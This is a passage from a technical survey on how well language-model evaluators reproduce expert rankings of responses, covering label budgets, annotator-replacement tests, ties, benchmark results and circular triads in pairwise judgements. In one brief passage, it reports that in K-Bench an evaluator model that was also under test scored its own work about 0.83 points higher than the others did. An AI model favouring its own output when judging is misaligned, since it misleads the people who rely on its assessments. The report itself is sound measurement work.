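That conclusion depends on the scoring method. With moderate noise in model B, the smallest sufficient budget used 40 to 240 labels per item when models were compared on the full distribution of labels. When they were compared on accuracy against the majority label, it used one or two labels per item on four of the five datasets. In a simulation with 2,500 toxicity labels, model A beat model B on accuracy 86% of the time with one label on each of 2,500 comments, but 41% of the time with 100 labels on each of 25 comments. The study used simulated categories, not rankings, and the researchers did not check the results by collecting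 new labels.

A test against a single reference order is closer to the accuracy case. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating n documents once each gave more stable results than rating n/2 documents twice each.

The product formula helps explain why. Suppose a tester can collect 600 expert orderings to compare two evaluators with true taus of 0.80 and 0.70. With one expert on each of 600 prompts, the expected difference between their scores is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. With three experts voting on each of 200 prompts, the expected difference rises to 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.088, but the standard error is about 1.7 times as large. One expert per prompt is better for telling the evaluators apart, but it doesn't show how far experts agree, so a second expert should rank at least some of the prompts.

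More experts are necessary if the reference has to be reliable for each response. If two experts' scores correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k experts as

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, uses this formula to choose the number of raters, with a target of 0.75. In *EuroExec*, the correlation between experts was 0.29 for rubric scores and 0.52 for checklists, so reaching 0.75 would take eight experts with the rubric but only three with the checklist. *EuroExec* used two experts, which gives about 0.45 for the rubric and 0.68 for the checklist.

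*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) examines some of the few datasets that publish several people's responses to each item and finds that even these have too few. An earlier version reports that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer.

These calculations can still be too optimistic, because one person's judgements of different items are related. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this in toxicity data where the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments. The number of labels needed to detect a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. *EuroExec* has 826 rankings from 47 people, or about 18 each. Its significance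 tests compare models question by question, so they probably overstate how certain the models' order is.

### When a model may replace an expert

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. The procedure requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The procedure leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, on each item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a win for both. The model beats an annotator if its share of wins is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin that allows for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple tests. For rankings, a tester could measure agreement on each prompt using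 tau.

The recommended margin is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, so a model can pass while being worse than the people it replaces. Suppose the model ties with an expert on 65% of the items, does worse on 25% and does better on 10%. The 15-point gap is within the 0.2 margin for experts, so with enough items the model wins the comparison.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With a simple prompt, none passed on summary ratings or on expert comparisons of chatbot conversations. With the best prompting method, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets.

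The newer *AltRA-Test* replaces one of three annotations per item with the model's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. The annotators don't have to be the same people throughout, but each item needs at least three annotations, one more than *EuroExec* has. Omar and colleagues tried the test with 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompt.

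One dataset also contained independent correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on that dataset, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is better evidence than agreement alone, but the task was recognising objects in images, where the right answer is much clearer than in a ranking of legal or business advice.

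When people disagree strongly, the older test is hard for any model to pass. In *AltRA-Test*, the margin grows with disagreement, so even random answers can pass if people agree barely better than chance. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using *AltRA-Test* only if agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

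### Noise or different values

Averaging several experts' orderings makes sense if they disagree because of mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) lists inexperience, misread instructions, difficult tasks and cognitive bias among the causes of disagreement, and describes using multiple annotators as a way to overcome it.

Research on machine translation suggests that more qualified raters and more context can remove some disagreement. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and saw a larger gap between human and machine translations. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) re-examined a claim that machine translation had matched human translation and found that professionals preferred the human translation when they ranked whole documents.

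The opposing view is that some disagreement reflects real differences in what people value. In the tenant's case, one lawyer may rank A above B because A explains how to dispute the charge, while another may prefer B because it is risky to give practical advice without seeing the lease. If 60% of lawyers prefer A, the majority order places A first, and an evaluator that prefers B is scored as wrong even though 40% of lawyers agree with it. Korn and Welty criticise the assumption that every input has one right label, especially for subjective matters such as harmful intent.

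Repeating the task with the same experts can help separate the two explanations. If all disagreement came from independent random errors, experts would disagree with their own earlier rankings as often as with one another's. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, annotators agreed with themselves more than with one another on all but one dataset, which suggests that some of the disagreement is stable. But disagreement can be stable without being about values, since an annotator may misunderstand the instructions in the same way twice or remember the earlier answer.

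Evidence from models that predict individual annotators' labels is also ambiguous. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that these models were less accurate for annotators who often disagreed with others, and that having less data on those annotators did not explain the difference. These annotators may label more erratically, or the models may learn majority views too readily to represent theirs.

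The choice of reference can affect which evaluator looks better. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators with different correct answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed *AltRA-Test*, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. They suggest testing the model against each group separately so that both are represented.

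Averaging expert orderings is easiest to defend for questions of fact, such as whether a landlord may keep the deposit, because a lawyer who gets the law wrong has made an error. Experts may also order two responses differently because they have different priorities, for example over whether practical steps are worth the risk. A single order would then present the majority's priorities as the correct answer, so the tester can instead report tau for each expert or group, or leave the pair unordered.

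## How closely do current models reproduce expert orderings?

In March 2026, Wen and colleagues reported that the best language model on their benchmark, *IF-RewardBench*, ordered responses with a mean tau-b of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people doing the same task. The people were trained college students who checked whether responses followed instructions, so these figures are weak evidence of how models compare with professionals. On *EuroExec*, DeepSeek V4-Pro agreed with the business experts more than the experts agreed with one another. How a model compares with people therefore depends on how much the people agree among themselves.

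### Ordering responses by how well they follow instructions

Each of the 842 instructions in *IF-RewardBench* contains about five constraints, such as a word limit, a format or a tone. Sixteen language models wrote the 6,011 responses, about seven per instruction, but all the responses to an instruction come from the same model. An evaluator therefore can't do well just by recognising the stronger model, which DeepSeek may have done on *EuroExec*.

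Two students independently marked whether each response followed each constraint, and an inspector resolved their disagreements. Where an instruction came with a script that could check the response, the script replaced the students. In the first round, the students' chance-corrected agreement was 0.67.

One response ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. Suppose the tenant wants an answer that stays under 150 words, names the relevant law and avoids jargon. Response P meets all three constraints, Q meets the first two, and R only avoids jargon. P ranks above both Q and R. Q and R remain unordered, although Q meets more constraints, because the rule includes no way to weigh one constraint against another.

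The annotators then reviewed the ordered pairs and kept 71.2%, removing doubtful ones such as those where the supposedly worse response was better written. That leaves about 11 of the 21 possible pairs among the seven responses to each instruction. The benchmark thus omits many of the comparisons that people would argue about, and the researchers had already excluded instructions that need highly specialised knowledge. Both choices probably help explain why the human score is so much higher than the agreement between experts on *EuroExec*.

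The evaluators in the table below received a checklist of the constraints and marked each response against it. A response's score was the share of constraints it was marked as following. The last column is the F1 score for violations, which combines the share of real violations that the evaluator caught with the share of its reported violations that were real.

| Evaluator, March 2026 | Tau-b | F1 for violations |
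|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | 0.681 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.610 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.496 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.181 | 0.251 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.089 | 0.297 |

The weaker models mostly fail by overlooking violations. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct had an F1 of 0.840 for followed constraints but only 0.251 for violations. Because the responses follow 74.6% of their constraints, an evaluator that marked every constraint as followed would have an F1 of about 0.85 for followed constraints, but it would give every response the same score and so could not rank them.

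The human score comes from a second group that repeated the marking, so it measures how closely two groups of people agree. If the groups were equally accurate, the product formula for expert error would give each group a tau of √0.755 = 0.87 against the true order, and Gemini-3-Pro a tau of 0.609/0.87 = 0.70. The reference went through extra checks, so it is probably more accurate than the second group. If the reference were perfect, tau against the true order would be 0.755 for the second group and 0.609 for Gemini-3-Pro. Under the formula's assumptions, people lead the best model by about 0.15 to 0.17.

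Dedicated reward models, which developers train to assess responses, did much worse. The eight tested scored between 0.020, barely better than guessing, and 0.133. But they had to judge each response as a whole, without the checklist, and general models also do worse that way. The fair comparison is therefore with the 0.513 that Gemini-3-Flash reached without the checklist, not with Gemini-3-Pro's 0.609.

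### What makes an order harder to reproduce

Scores on *IF-RewardBench* fall as instructions contain more constraints, partly because small errors in judging individual constraints add up to larger errors in the order. Suppose an evaluator has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each constraint for each response, and two responses differ on a single constraint. If the instruction has no other constraints, the evaluator ranks the better response higher 81% of the time, ties the two 18% of the time and reverses them 1% of the time. With four more constraints on which the responses are equally good, these figures become 66%, 26% and 8%.

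Scores also drop in conversations of four or more turns. Models do better on constraints about numbers and formats, where the standard is explicit. They fall furthest behind people on style and on constraints that depend on the social situation.

Responses from stronger models are harder to rank, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the responses' higher quality and smaller differences. Including bad responses in a test can hide this difficulty. Landesberg found that GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain over a random pick when each prompt had four similar responses. Adding a deliberately unhelpful response raised this to 67.2%, though GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart.

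More computation helps some models. When Wen and colleagues took a majority vote over five judgements, GLM-4.6's tau-b rose from 0.422 to 0.484, but Qwen-3-32B's rose only from 0.285 to 0.296. Adding more votes did not clearly improve either model. Turning off GLM-4.6's step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect, lowering its tau-b to 0.284.

A correct order also doesn't prove that the evaluator noticed the right fault. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of conversations in which one conversation contains a single planted flaw. The evaluator gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw. Among the 21 models tested in May 2026, the strongest and weakest were nearly 1,200 Elo points apart. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the strongest model would succeed 999 times in 1,000 on a pair that the weakest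 gets right half the time. The weaker models tended to give the same diagnosis whatever the flaw was. The generator sets the correct answers in advance, so the test measures fault-finding, not agreement with an expert order.

### Orders that change when the prompt is rephrased

An evaluator may match the reference order with one wording of a prompt and miss it with another. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) measures how often this happens. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, such as in formality or level of detail. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that only that response suits, and two paraphrases of that prompt. In a set about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. A good evaluator should rank a different response first for each prompt.

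The reference therefore marks only one response per prompt as best and leaves the other three unordered. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people checked a random fifth of the sets, so this isn't an expert ordering either.

Consistency is the share of cases in which the evaluator puts all four responses in the same order for all three wordings, so a single swap between neighbours counts as a failure. The table compares a small reward model with two large general models, each tested with listwise and pointwise judgement.

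| Evaluator, May 2026 | Pairwise accuracy | Best response first | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, listwise | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, listwise | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, pointwise | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, pointwise | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The large models nearly matched the reward model's accuracy when they ordered the whole set, but they rarely gave the same order for all three wordings. The two large models' consistency was close to 12.5%, which is what a model would score if it returned its usual order half the time, independently for each wording. The reward model's 58% corresponds to returning the usual order about five times in six. Random guessing would produce three identical orders once in 576 tries. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 1.6%,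 so size helps a little.

However, low consistency isn't always a fault. Of the six pairs, only the three that include the best response have a correct answer. An evaluator could always put that response first, order the other three at random, and have a consistency of only 2.8%. The two large models put the best response first only about half the time, so their instability probably affected first place too, but the measure doesn't distinguish changes in first place from harmless reordering of the other three.

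High consistency does not show that a model reproduces expert orderings, since an evaluator that ignored the prompt and always sorted by length would be perfectly consistent. Its pairwise accuracy would be 50%, and it would put the best response first 25% of the time, because each of the four responses is best for one of the prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2's pointwise results are only slightly better than that. Ties may partly explain its low scores, since both accuracy measures count a tie with the best response as an error.

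The results depend heavily on how the responses differ. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had a pairwise accuracy of 68.0% on *RMGAP*, close to the best result, but scored 0.133 on *IF-RewardBench*. Responses in *RMGAP* differ widely in style by design, whereas the annotators for *IF-RewardBench* removed pairs with large differences in style, so evaluators have to notice broken constraints. The model seems good at matching a response to the requested style but poor at checking whether it meets the user's constraints.

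### How much of the order ties conceal

Some evaluators can tell responses apart better than their scores suggest. In Landesberg's March 2026 study, GPT-5 tied about 67% of pairs when it scored responses separately, but direct comparison recovered much of the missing order. When GPT-5 directly compared 3,662 tied pairs in which one response was better according to the reference, it made a choice 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of the cases. Over all 7,000 pairs in the comparison, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%.

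These figures are for choosing between two responses, which is easier than choosing among four. Also, 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, and GPT-5 got nearly all of those right, which raised the recovery figures, though both methods used the same pairs. The reference was also not an expert ordering.

The evidence is mixed on whether pairwise choices or separate scores work better with four responses. Landesberg combined the available pairwise choices for 3,741 prompts and found a recovery of 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for separate scores, but hardly any of these prompts had choices for all six pairs. Two smaller trials, in which the evaluator compared every pair, favoured separate scores.

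| Evaluator | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing all six pairs also used more than twice as many tokens. The trials are too small to show which method is better. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was 79.8% on these 40 prompts and 21.0% on the full 5,000, a much larger difference than that between the two methods. Pairwise choices can also contradict one another, which can't happen when there is only one pair.

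Breaking ties does not by itself recover the order. In a pilot with 500 prompts, scoring every response five times and averaging the scores reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Many of the new differences between scores were apparently noise or too small to matter.

Recovery depends on the model as well as the form of the question, so GPT-5's 21.0% isn't typical of every model. With separate scores on a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery was 69.4% for GPT-5.2, 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 43.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 23.8% for Gemini-2.5-flash and 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. A result for one evaluator is therefore weak evidence about another, even from the same developer.

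### Why models rank systems better than responses

Evaluators agree with people much more when they rank whole systems than when they rank responses. In *JuStRank*, from December 2024, the best evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, ranked 63 systems with a tau of 0.83 against the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. The tenth-best, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a tau of 0.78. When the same two models ordered responses on *IF-RewardBench*, their tau-b values were only 0.181 and 0.089.

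The two tests use different tasks and references, so the comparison is rough. Gera and colleagues also tried several prompts and several ways of averaging for each model and listed the best result, which somewhat inflates the system-level figures. Still, one would expect averaging over prompts to produce a difference this large.

Suppose system A's response is better than system B's on 60% of prompts, and an evaluator picks the better response 60% of the time. That accuracy corresponds to a tau of only 0.20. The evaluator will prefer A on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the prompts, which ranks A above B about 81% of the time over 500 prompts and more than 99% of the time over 5,000. Wider gaps between systems take fewer prompts to detect, and a field of 63 systems, from weak to strong, contains many wide gaps.

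The calculation assumes that the evaluator's errors don't favour either system. Suppose it is biased towards B's style, so that it is right on only 50% of the prompts where A is better but on 70% of those where B is better. Its overall accuracy is 58%, almost the same as before. But it now picks A on only 42% of the prompts, so over 500 prompts it will almost certainly wrongly rank B first, and adding more prompts makes this error even more likely.

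Gera and colleagues found such biases. Most evaluators overrated Athene-70B and often ranked it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the evaluators. Evaluators with stronger biases tended to rank systems less accurately (the correlation between bias and ranking quality was −0.56).

Some evaluators exaggerated the difference between strong and weak systems, and these also tended to rank systems better. For instance, they preferred the stronger system on over 90% of prompts when people preferred it on about 80%. This distorts the size of the gap but makes the order easier to establish with few prompts. A good system-level tau therefore doesn't mean that the evaluator's win rates are accurate.

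### Agreement among newer models

*K-Bench*, from August 2026, used newer evaluators (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5) to assess nine models' work on 178 scientific requests. The evaluators' rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.955, which corresponds to an average Spearman's rho of 0.93.

On individual pieces of work, the average rho between evaluators was lower, at 0.83. This figure is still not comparable with a response-level result, because it pools the work on all the requests in one list. Some of the differences were also easy to see, with unfinished work averaging 2.18 out of 10, compared with 6.73 for the rest.

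The evaluators agreed much less about absolute quality. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average score of 5.37, Grok 4.5 gave 6.24 and Qwen3.8 Max gave 6.38. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 22.2% of the work fully successful, compared with 48.9% for Qwen3.8 Max. Of the eight aspects they scored, they differed most on scientific accuracy (by 1.47 points on average) and least on communication (0.59). Judging accuracy requires more knowledge of the field than judging readability does.

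The W of 0.955 measures agreement among three models, because no human scored any of the work. The benchmark's results suggest that the ranking would change little with another evaluator of this kind, but they don't show that experts would produce the same ranking.

Even these three evaluators disagreed about first place. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the nine models under test, ranked itself first, while the other two preferred Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, compared with 8.15 and 8.29 from the others. After adjustment for its general strictness and the quality of its work, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models in the combined ranking. Grok 4.5, which was also under test, favoured itself by only 0.11. Disagreements like this have little effect on rank correlations. If two rankings of nine models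 differ only in the order of the top two, tau is still 0.94.

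## Why do pairwise judgements contradict one another?

Direct comparison helped GPT-5 separate responses that it had scored equally, but pairwise choices can form a cycle, such as B over C, C over E and E over B. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith called such a cycle a circular triad in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1940) and proposed counting these triads to see how consistent a judge is. Chance errors, competing criteria and a tendency to favour whichever response comes first can all produce cycles.

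### Counting the cycles

Suppose the model in the tenant's case compares all ten pairs, with these results.

| Response | Beats | Wins (s) | s(s − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 4 | 6 |
| B | C, D | 2 | 1 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | B | 1 | 0 |

Five responses form ten triples. If a triple has no cycle, exactly one response beats the other two, and in a cycle none does. A response with s wins beats both of the others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so the last column adds up to the number of triples without a cycle. The number of circular triads is therefore

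T = C(n, 3) − sum of C(s, 2) = 10 − 8 = 2

where C(n, 3) is the number of triples and C(s, 2) is another way of writing s(s − 1)/2. The two triads are B, C, E and B, D, E.

The coefficient of consistency, zeta, compares this count with the largest possible one:

zeta = 1 − T/T_max

T_max, the largest possible number of circular triads, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. For five responses T_max is 5, so two circular triads give a zeta of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

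A zeta of 0.6 is not much better than chance. Tossing a coin for each of the ten pairs gives 2.5 triads on average, or a zeta of 0.5, and 480 of the 1,024 possible patterns (47%) have a zeta of 0.6 or more. As with tau, the tester needs to average zeta over many prompts to learn much about an evaluator.

Errors also affect zeta and tau very differently. The model's choices above differ from the lawyer's order on only one pair, E over B, but that one choice creates both triads. The ranking B, A, C, E, D differs from the lawyer's on two pairs and still has a zeta of 1, because swapping two neighbours produces another ranking, which has no triads. If an evaluator reverses a single pair, the number of triads equals the number of responses between the two in the true order, so preferring E to A instead would create three.

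### Random error

Suppose the true order is X, Y, Z, and the evaluator gets each pair right with probability p, independently of the others. Two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In one, the evaluator gets X–Y and Y–Z right but prefers Z to X, which has probability p²(1 − p). In the other, it gets X–Y and Y–Z wrong and X–Z right, which has probability p(1 − p)². Together,

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

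An evaluator that is right on 80% of pairs therefore makes 16% of triads circular on average, and one that guesses at random makes 25% circular. With five responses, the first evaluator produces an average of 1.6 circular triads, and its mean zeta is 0.68.

Most errors don't produce cycles. At 80% accuracy, 49% of triples contain at least one mistake, but only 16% are cyclic. In the other 33%, the choices form a consistent but wrong ranking.

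Real pairs also differ in difficulty, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that allows for this. If an evaluator is right 70% of the time on neighbouring responses and 95% of the time on the best and worst of the three, the probability of a cycle is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95, or 11%. Its average accuracy over the three pairs is 78%, and using that average in p(1 − p) would give 17%. An evaluator that rarely confuses very good responses with very bad ones therefore forms fewer cycles than its average accuracy suggests.

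The derivation does not require X, Y, Z to be the experts' order. If an evaluator sorts by length with an occasional slip, p is close to 1 relative to the order by length, so cycles are rare. The cycle rate measures how much an evaluator's choices deviate from its own order.

The word "random" can also mislead when applied to a language model's errors. At temperature 0, the setting that removes most of the chance from a model's choice of words, a model gives nearly the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt. Errors that have nothing to do with the quality of the responses may therefore recur every time, in which case asking again doesn't help.

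### Several criteria

An evaluator's judgements can also form a cycle when the evaluator applies a sensible rule correctly to every pair. Suppose three responses rank as follows on three criteria.

| Response | Accuracy | Practical help | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| G | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| H | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

If the evaluator prefers whichever response is better on more criteria, it chooses F over G, G over H, and H over F, each time by two criteria to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern for voters in 1785, and the three lawyers' majority choices formed such a cycle. Here the criteria take the place of the voters. The cycle arises because the rule counts criteria but ignores how much better a response is on each. A rubric avoids this by adding up points.

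A cycle can also arise when a judge attends to different criteria for different pairs. Amos Tversky tested this on people in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The prizes appeared as numbers and the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles seemed about equally likely to pay. Eight students chose from each pair 20 times. Most tended to take the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between the two extremes, which makes a cycle.

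An evaluator would behave the same way if it chose the more accurate response when the two differed by at least two points in accuracy, and the clearer one otherwise. Suppose three responses score 8, 7 and 6 for accuracy and 5, 7 and 9 for clarity. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, both on clarity, but the first beats the third on accuracy.

Tversky's experiment doesn't show how common such cycles are, because he picked its eight students from eighteen for leaning towards them in a trial session. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (1985) and found clear evidence of intransitivity in only one of the eight. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that most data of this kind fit people whose ranking is transitive at any moment but varies over time.

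When a language model's judgements form a cycle across three separate calls, the cause may likewise be shifting criteria or a single criterion that the model applies unreliably. Repeating the comparisons with reworded prompts would help to tell these apart, since shifting criteria should keep producing the same cycle.

### Order of presentation

Position bias can produce cycles when responses are close in quality. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 8, 7 and 6, and the evaluator picks the first one shown unless the second is better by at least 1.5 points. It always prefers the 8 to the 6, but in the other two pairs it picks whichever response comes first. If the 7 is shown before the 8, and the 6 before the 7, the evaluator prefers 7 to 8, 8 to 6, and 6 to 7. If the order within each pair is random, this cycle occurs one time in four.

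Whether a strong bias produces cycles depends on how the tester orders the responses within each pair. If the order is random, an evaluator that always picks the first response is in effect choosing at random, and it forms cycles in 25% of triples. But if the tester always lists the responses alphabetically by model name, the evaluator ranks them alphabetically, and its zeta is a perfect 1.

Suppose the tester in the first example swaps the positions and records a tie when the two judgements conflict. Then 8 ties with 7, and 7 with 6, but 8 still beats 6. The cycle is gone, but the result still doesn't fit any ranking with ties, because two responses that both tie with a third should also tie with each other. This is a much milder fault than a cycle, since differences too small to notice one at a time can add up to a noticeable one. Measures of non-transitivity often count both patterns,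 which makes their results easy to misread.

### How often GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo were inconsistent

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had these two models compare responses to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. For each instruction, they took responses from three models and had the evaluator compare every pair twice in each order. They averaged the probability the evaluator gave to each response being better. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie, and an instruction counted as non-transitive if the three results didn't fit any ranking, with or without ties.

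The table shows the share of non-transitive instructions both under this definition and without the tie band, when any average above 0.5 counts as a win. Exact ties are rare, so almost all the instructions counted as non-transitive without the band contain real cycles.

| Models whose responses were compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
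|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo was more often inconsistent when the models being compared were close in quality, as would be expected from either random error or position bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of inconsistency was high throughout, but nearly all of it came from ties. The order of the responses affected at least one of its three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging its preferences across the two orders left most of them near 0.5.

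After averaging GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences, Xu and colleagues found cycles in 2% or less of instructions. If the tiny differences from 0.5 had been random, about 25% would have produced cycles. They suggest that other biases, such as one towards longer responses, decided these close cases. Such a bias produces consistent rankings regardless of quality.

GPT-4-Turbo's low cycle rate doesn't show that it was accurate. By the p(1 − p) formula, a cycle rate of 2.86% means that it followed some fixed order on about 97% of pairs. Experts are unlikely to agree with GPT-4-Turbo nearly that often on three models of similar quality. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 65.7% agreement rate among human annotators on open-ended comparisons.

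Counting cycles also doesn't show how narrowly an evaluator avoided one, so Xu and colleagues added a soft measure based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a strength. The difference in strength between two responses determines the odds that one beats the other. If an evaluator prefers X to Y and Y to Z with a probability of 0.8 each, the odds are 4 to 1 both times, so it should prefer X to Z with odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. A probability of 0.55 would be much too low, even though it would not create a cycle. The soft measure predicts the probability for each pair from the other two, calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, and averages the three results.

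The result was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.26 to 0.27 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, where 0 is a perfect fit. The two models differ more clearly on this measure than in their cycle rates, but the measure depends on more than transitivity. An evaluator that preferred X to Z with a probability of 0.85 would have perfectly transitive preferences and still score above 0.

#### What swapping the positions changed

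Judging each pair in both orders, rather than assigning positions at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity by 17% to 44%. The reduction was smallest when all three models were close in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, using both orders slightly increased non-transitivity because it turned confident choices based on position into near-ties.

For the three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences on all three pairs stayed the same when the responses swapped places for 217 of the 805 instructions. Its preferences were non-transitive for only one of these, compared with 67 of the other 588 (11%). Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one, and they attribute the rest to the evaluator's reasoning. In this group of models, the only evidence for that second cause is a single instruction. The comparison may also overstate the effect of position,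 because position matters most when responses are similar in quality, and such responses would produce more inconsistencies even without position bias.

#### Whole models

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models, which form 1,140 triples. The few inconsistent instructions had little effect on the averages. When they used random positions and a single call per comparison, one cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

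Even without cycles, the average win rates weren't fully consistent. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the 20 models, drew with GPT-4o (0.50), and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have had 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus too, but it had 0.72. Small discrepancies like this can affect benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed opponent. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the opponent in turn, two of the resulting rankings put, on average, only 61% of the models in the same place.

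### Reasoning before answering

The evidence suggests that an evaluator contradicts itself more when it first explains its reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured intransitivity on MT-Bench, which has 160 prompts with six responses each. The table gives the share of intransitive triples.

| How the evaluator compared responses | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, without | Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, without |
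|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named a winner in each order, with conflicts counted as ties | 2.6% | 2.2% | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Averaged the probabilities from both orders | 0.7% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Scored responses separately, then compared the score distributions | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

This definition also covers some patterns with ties, for example if X beats Y, Y ties with Z, and X does not beat Z. Fewer ties probably account for most of the large drop from the first row to the second, because averaging the probabilities keeps a slight preference that a forced answer would lose.

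Separate scores normally can't form a cycle, but those in the last row can, because the evaluator gives each response a range of possible scores with probabilities, and the comparison is won by the response more likely to score higher. For example, if X gets 2, 4 or 9, Y gets 1, 6 or 8, and Z gets 3, 5 or 7, all equally likely, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X in five of nine combinations each, although all three average 5. The rates in the table suggest that such distributions are rare in practice. Comparing the averages would avoid the problem.

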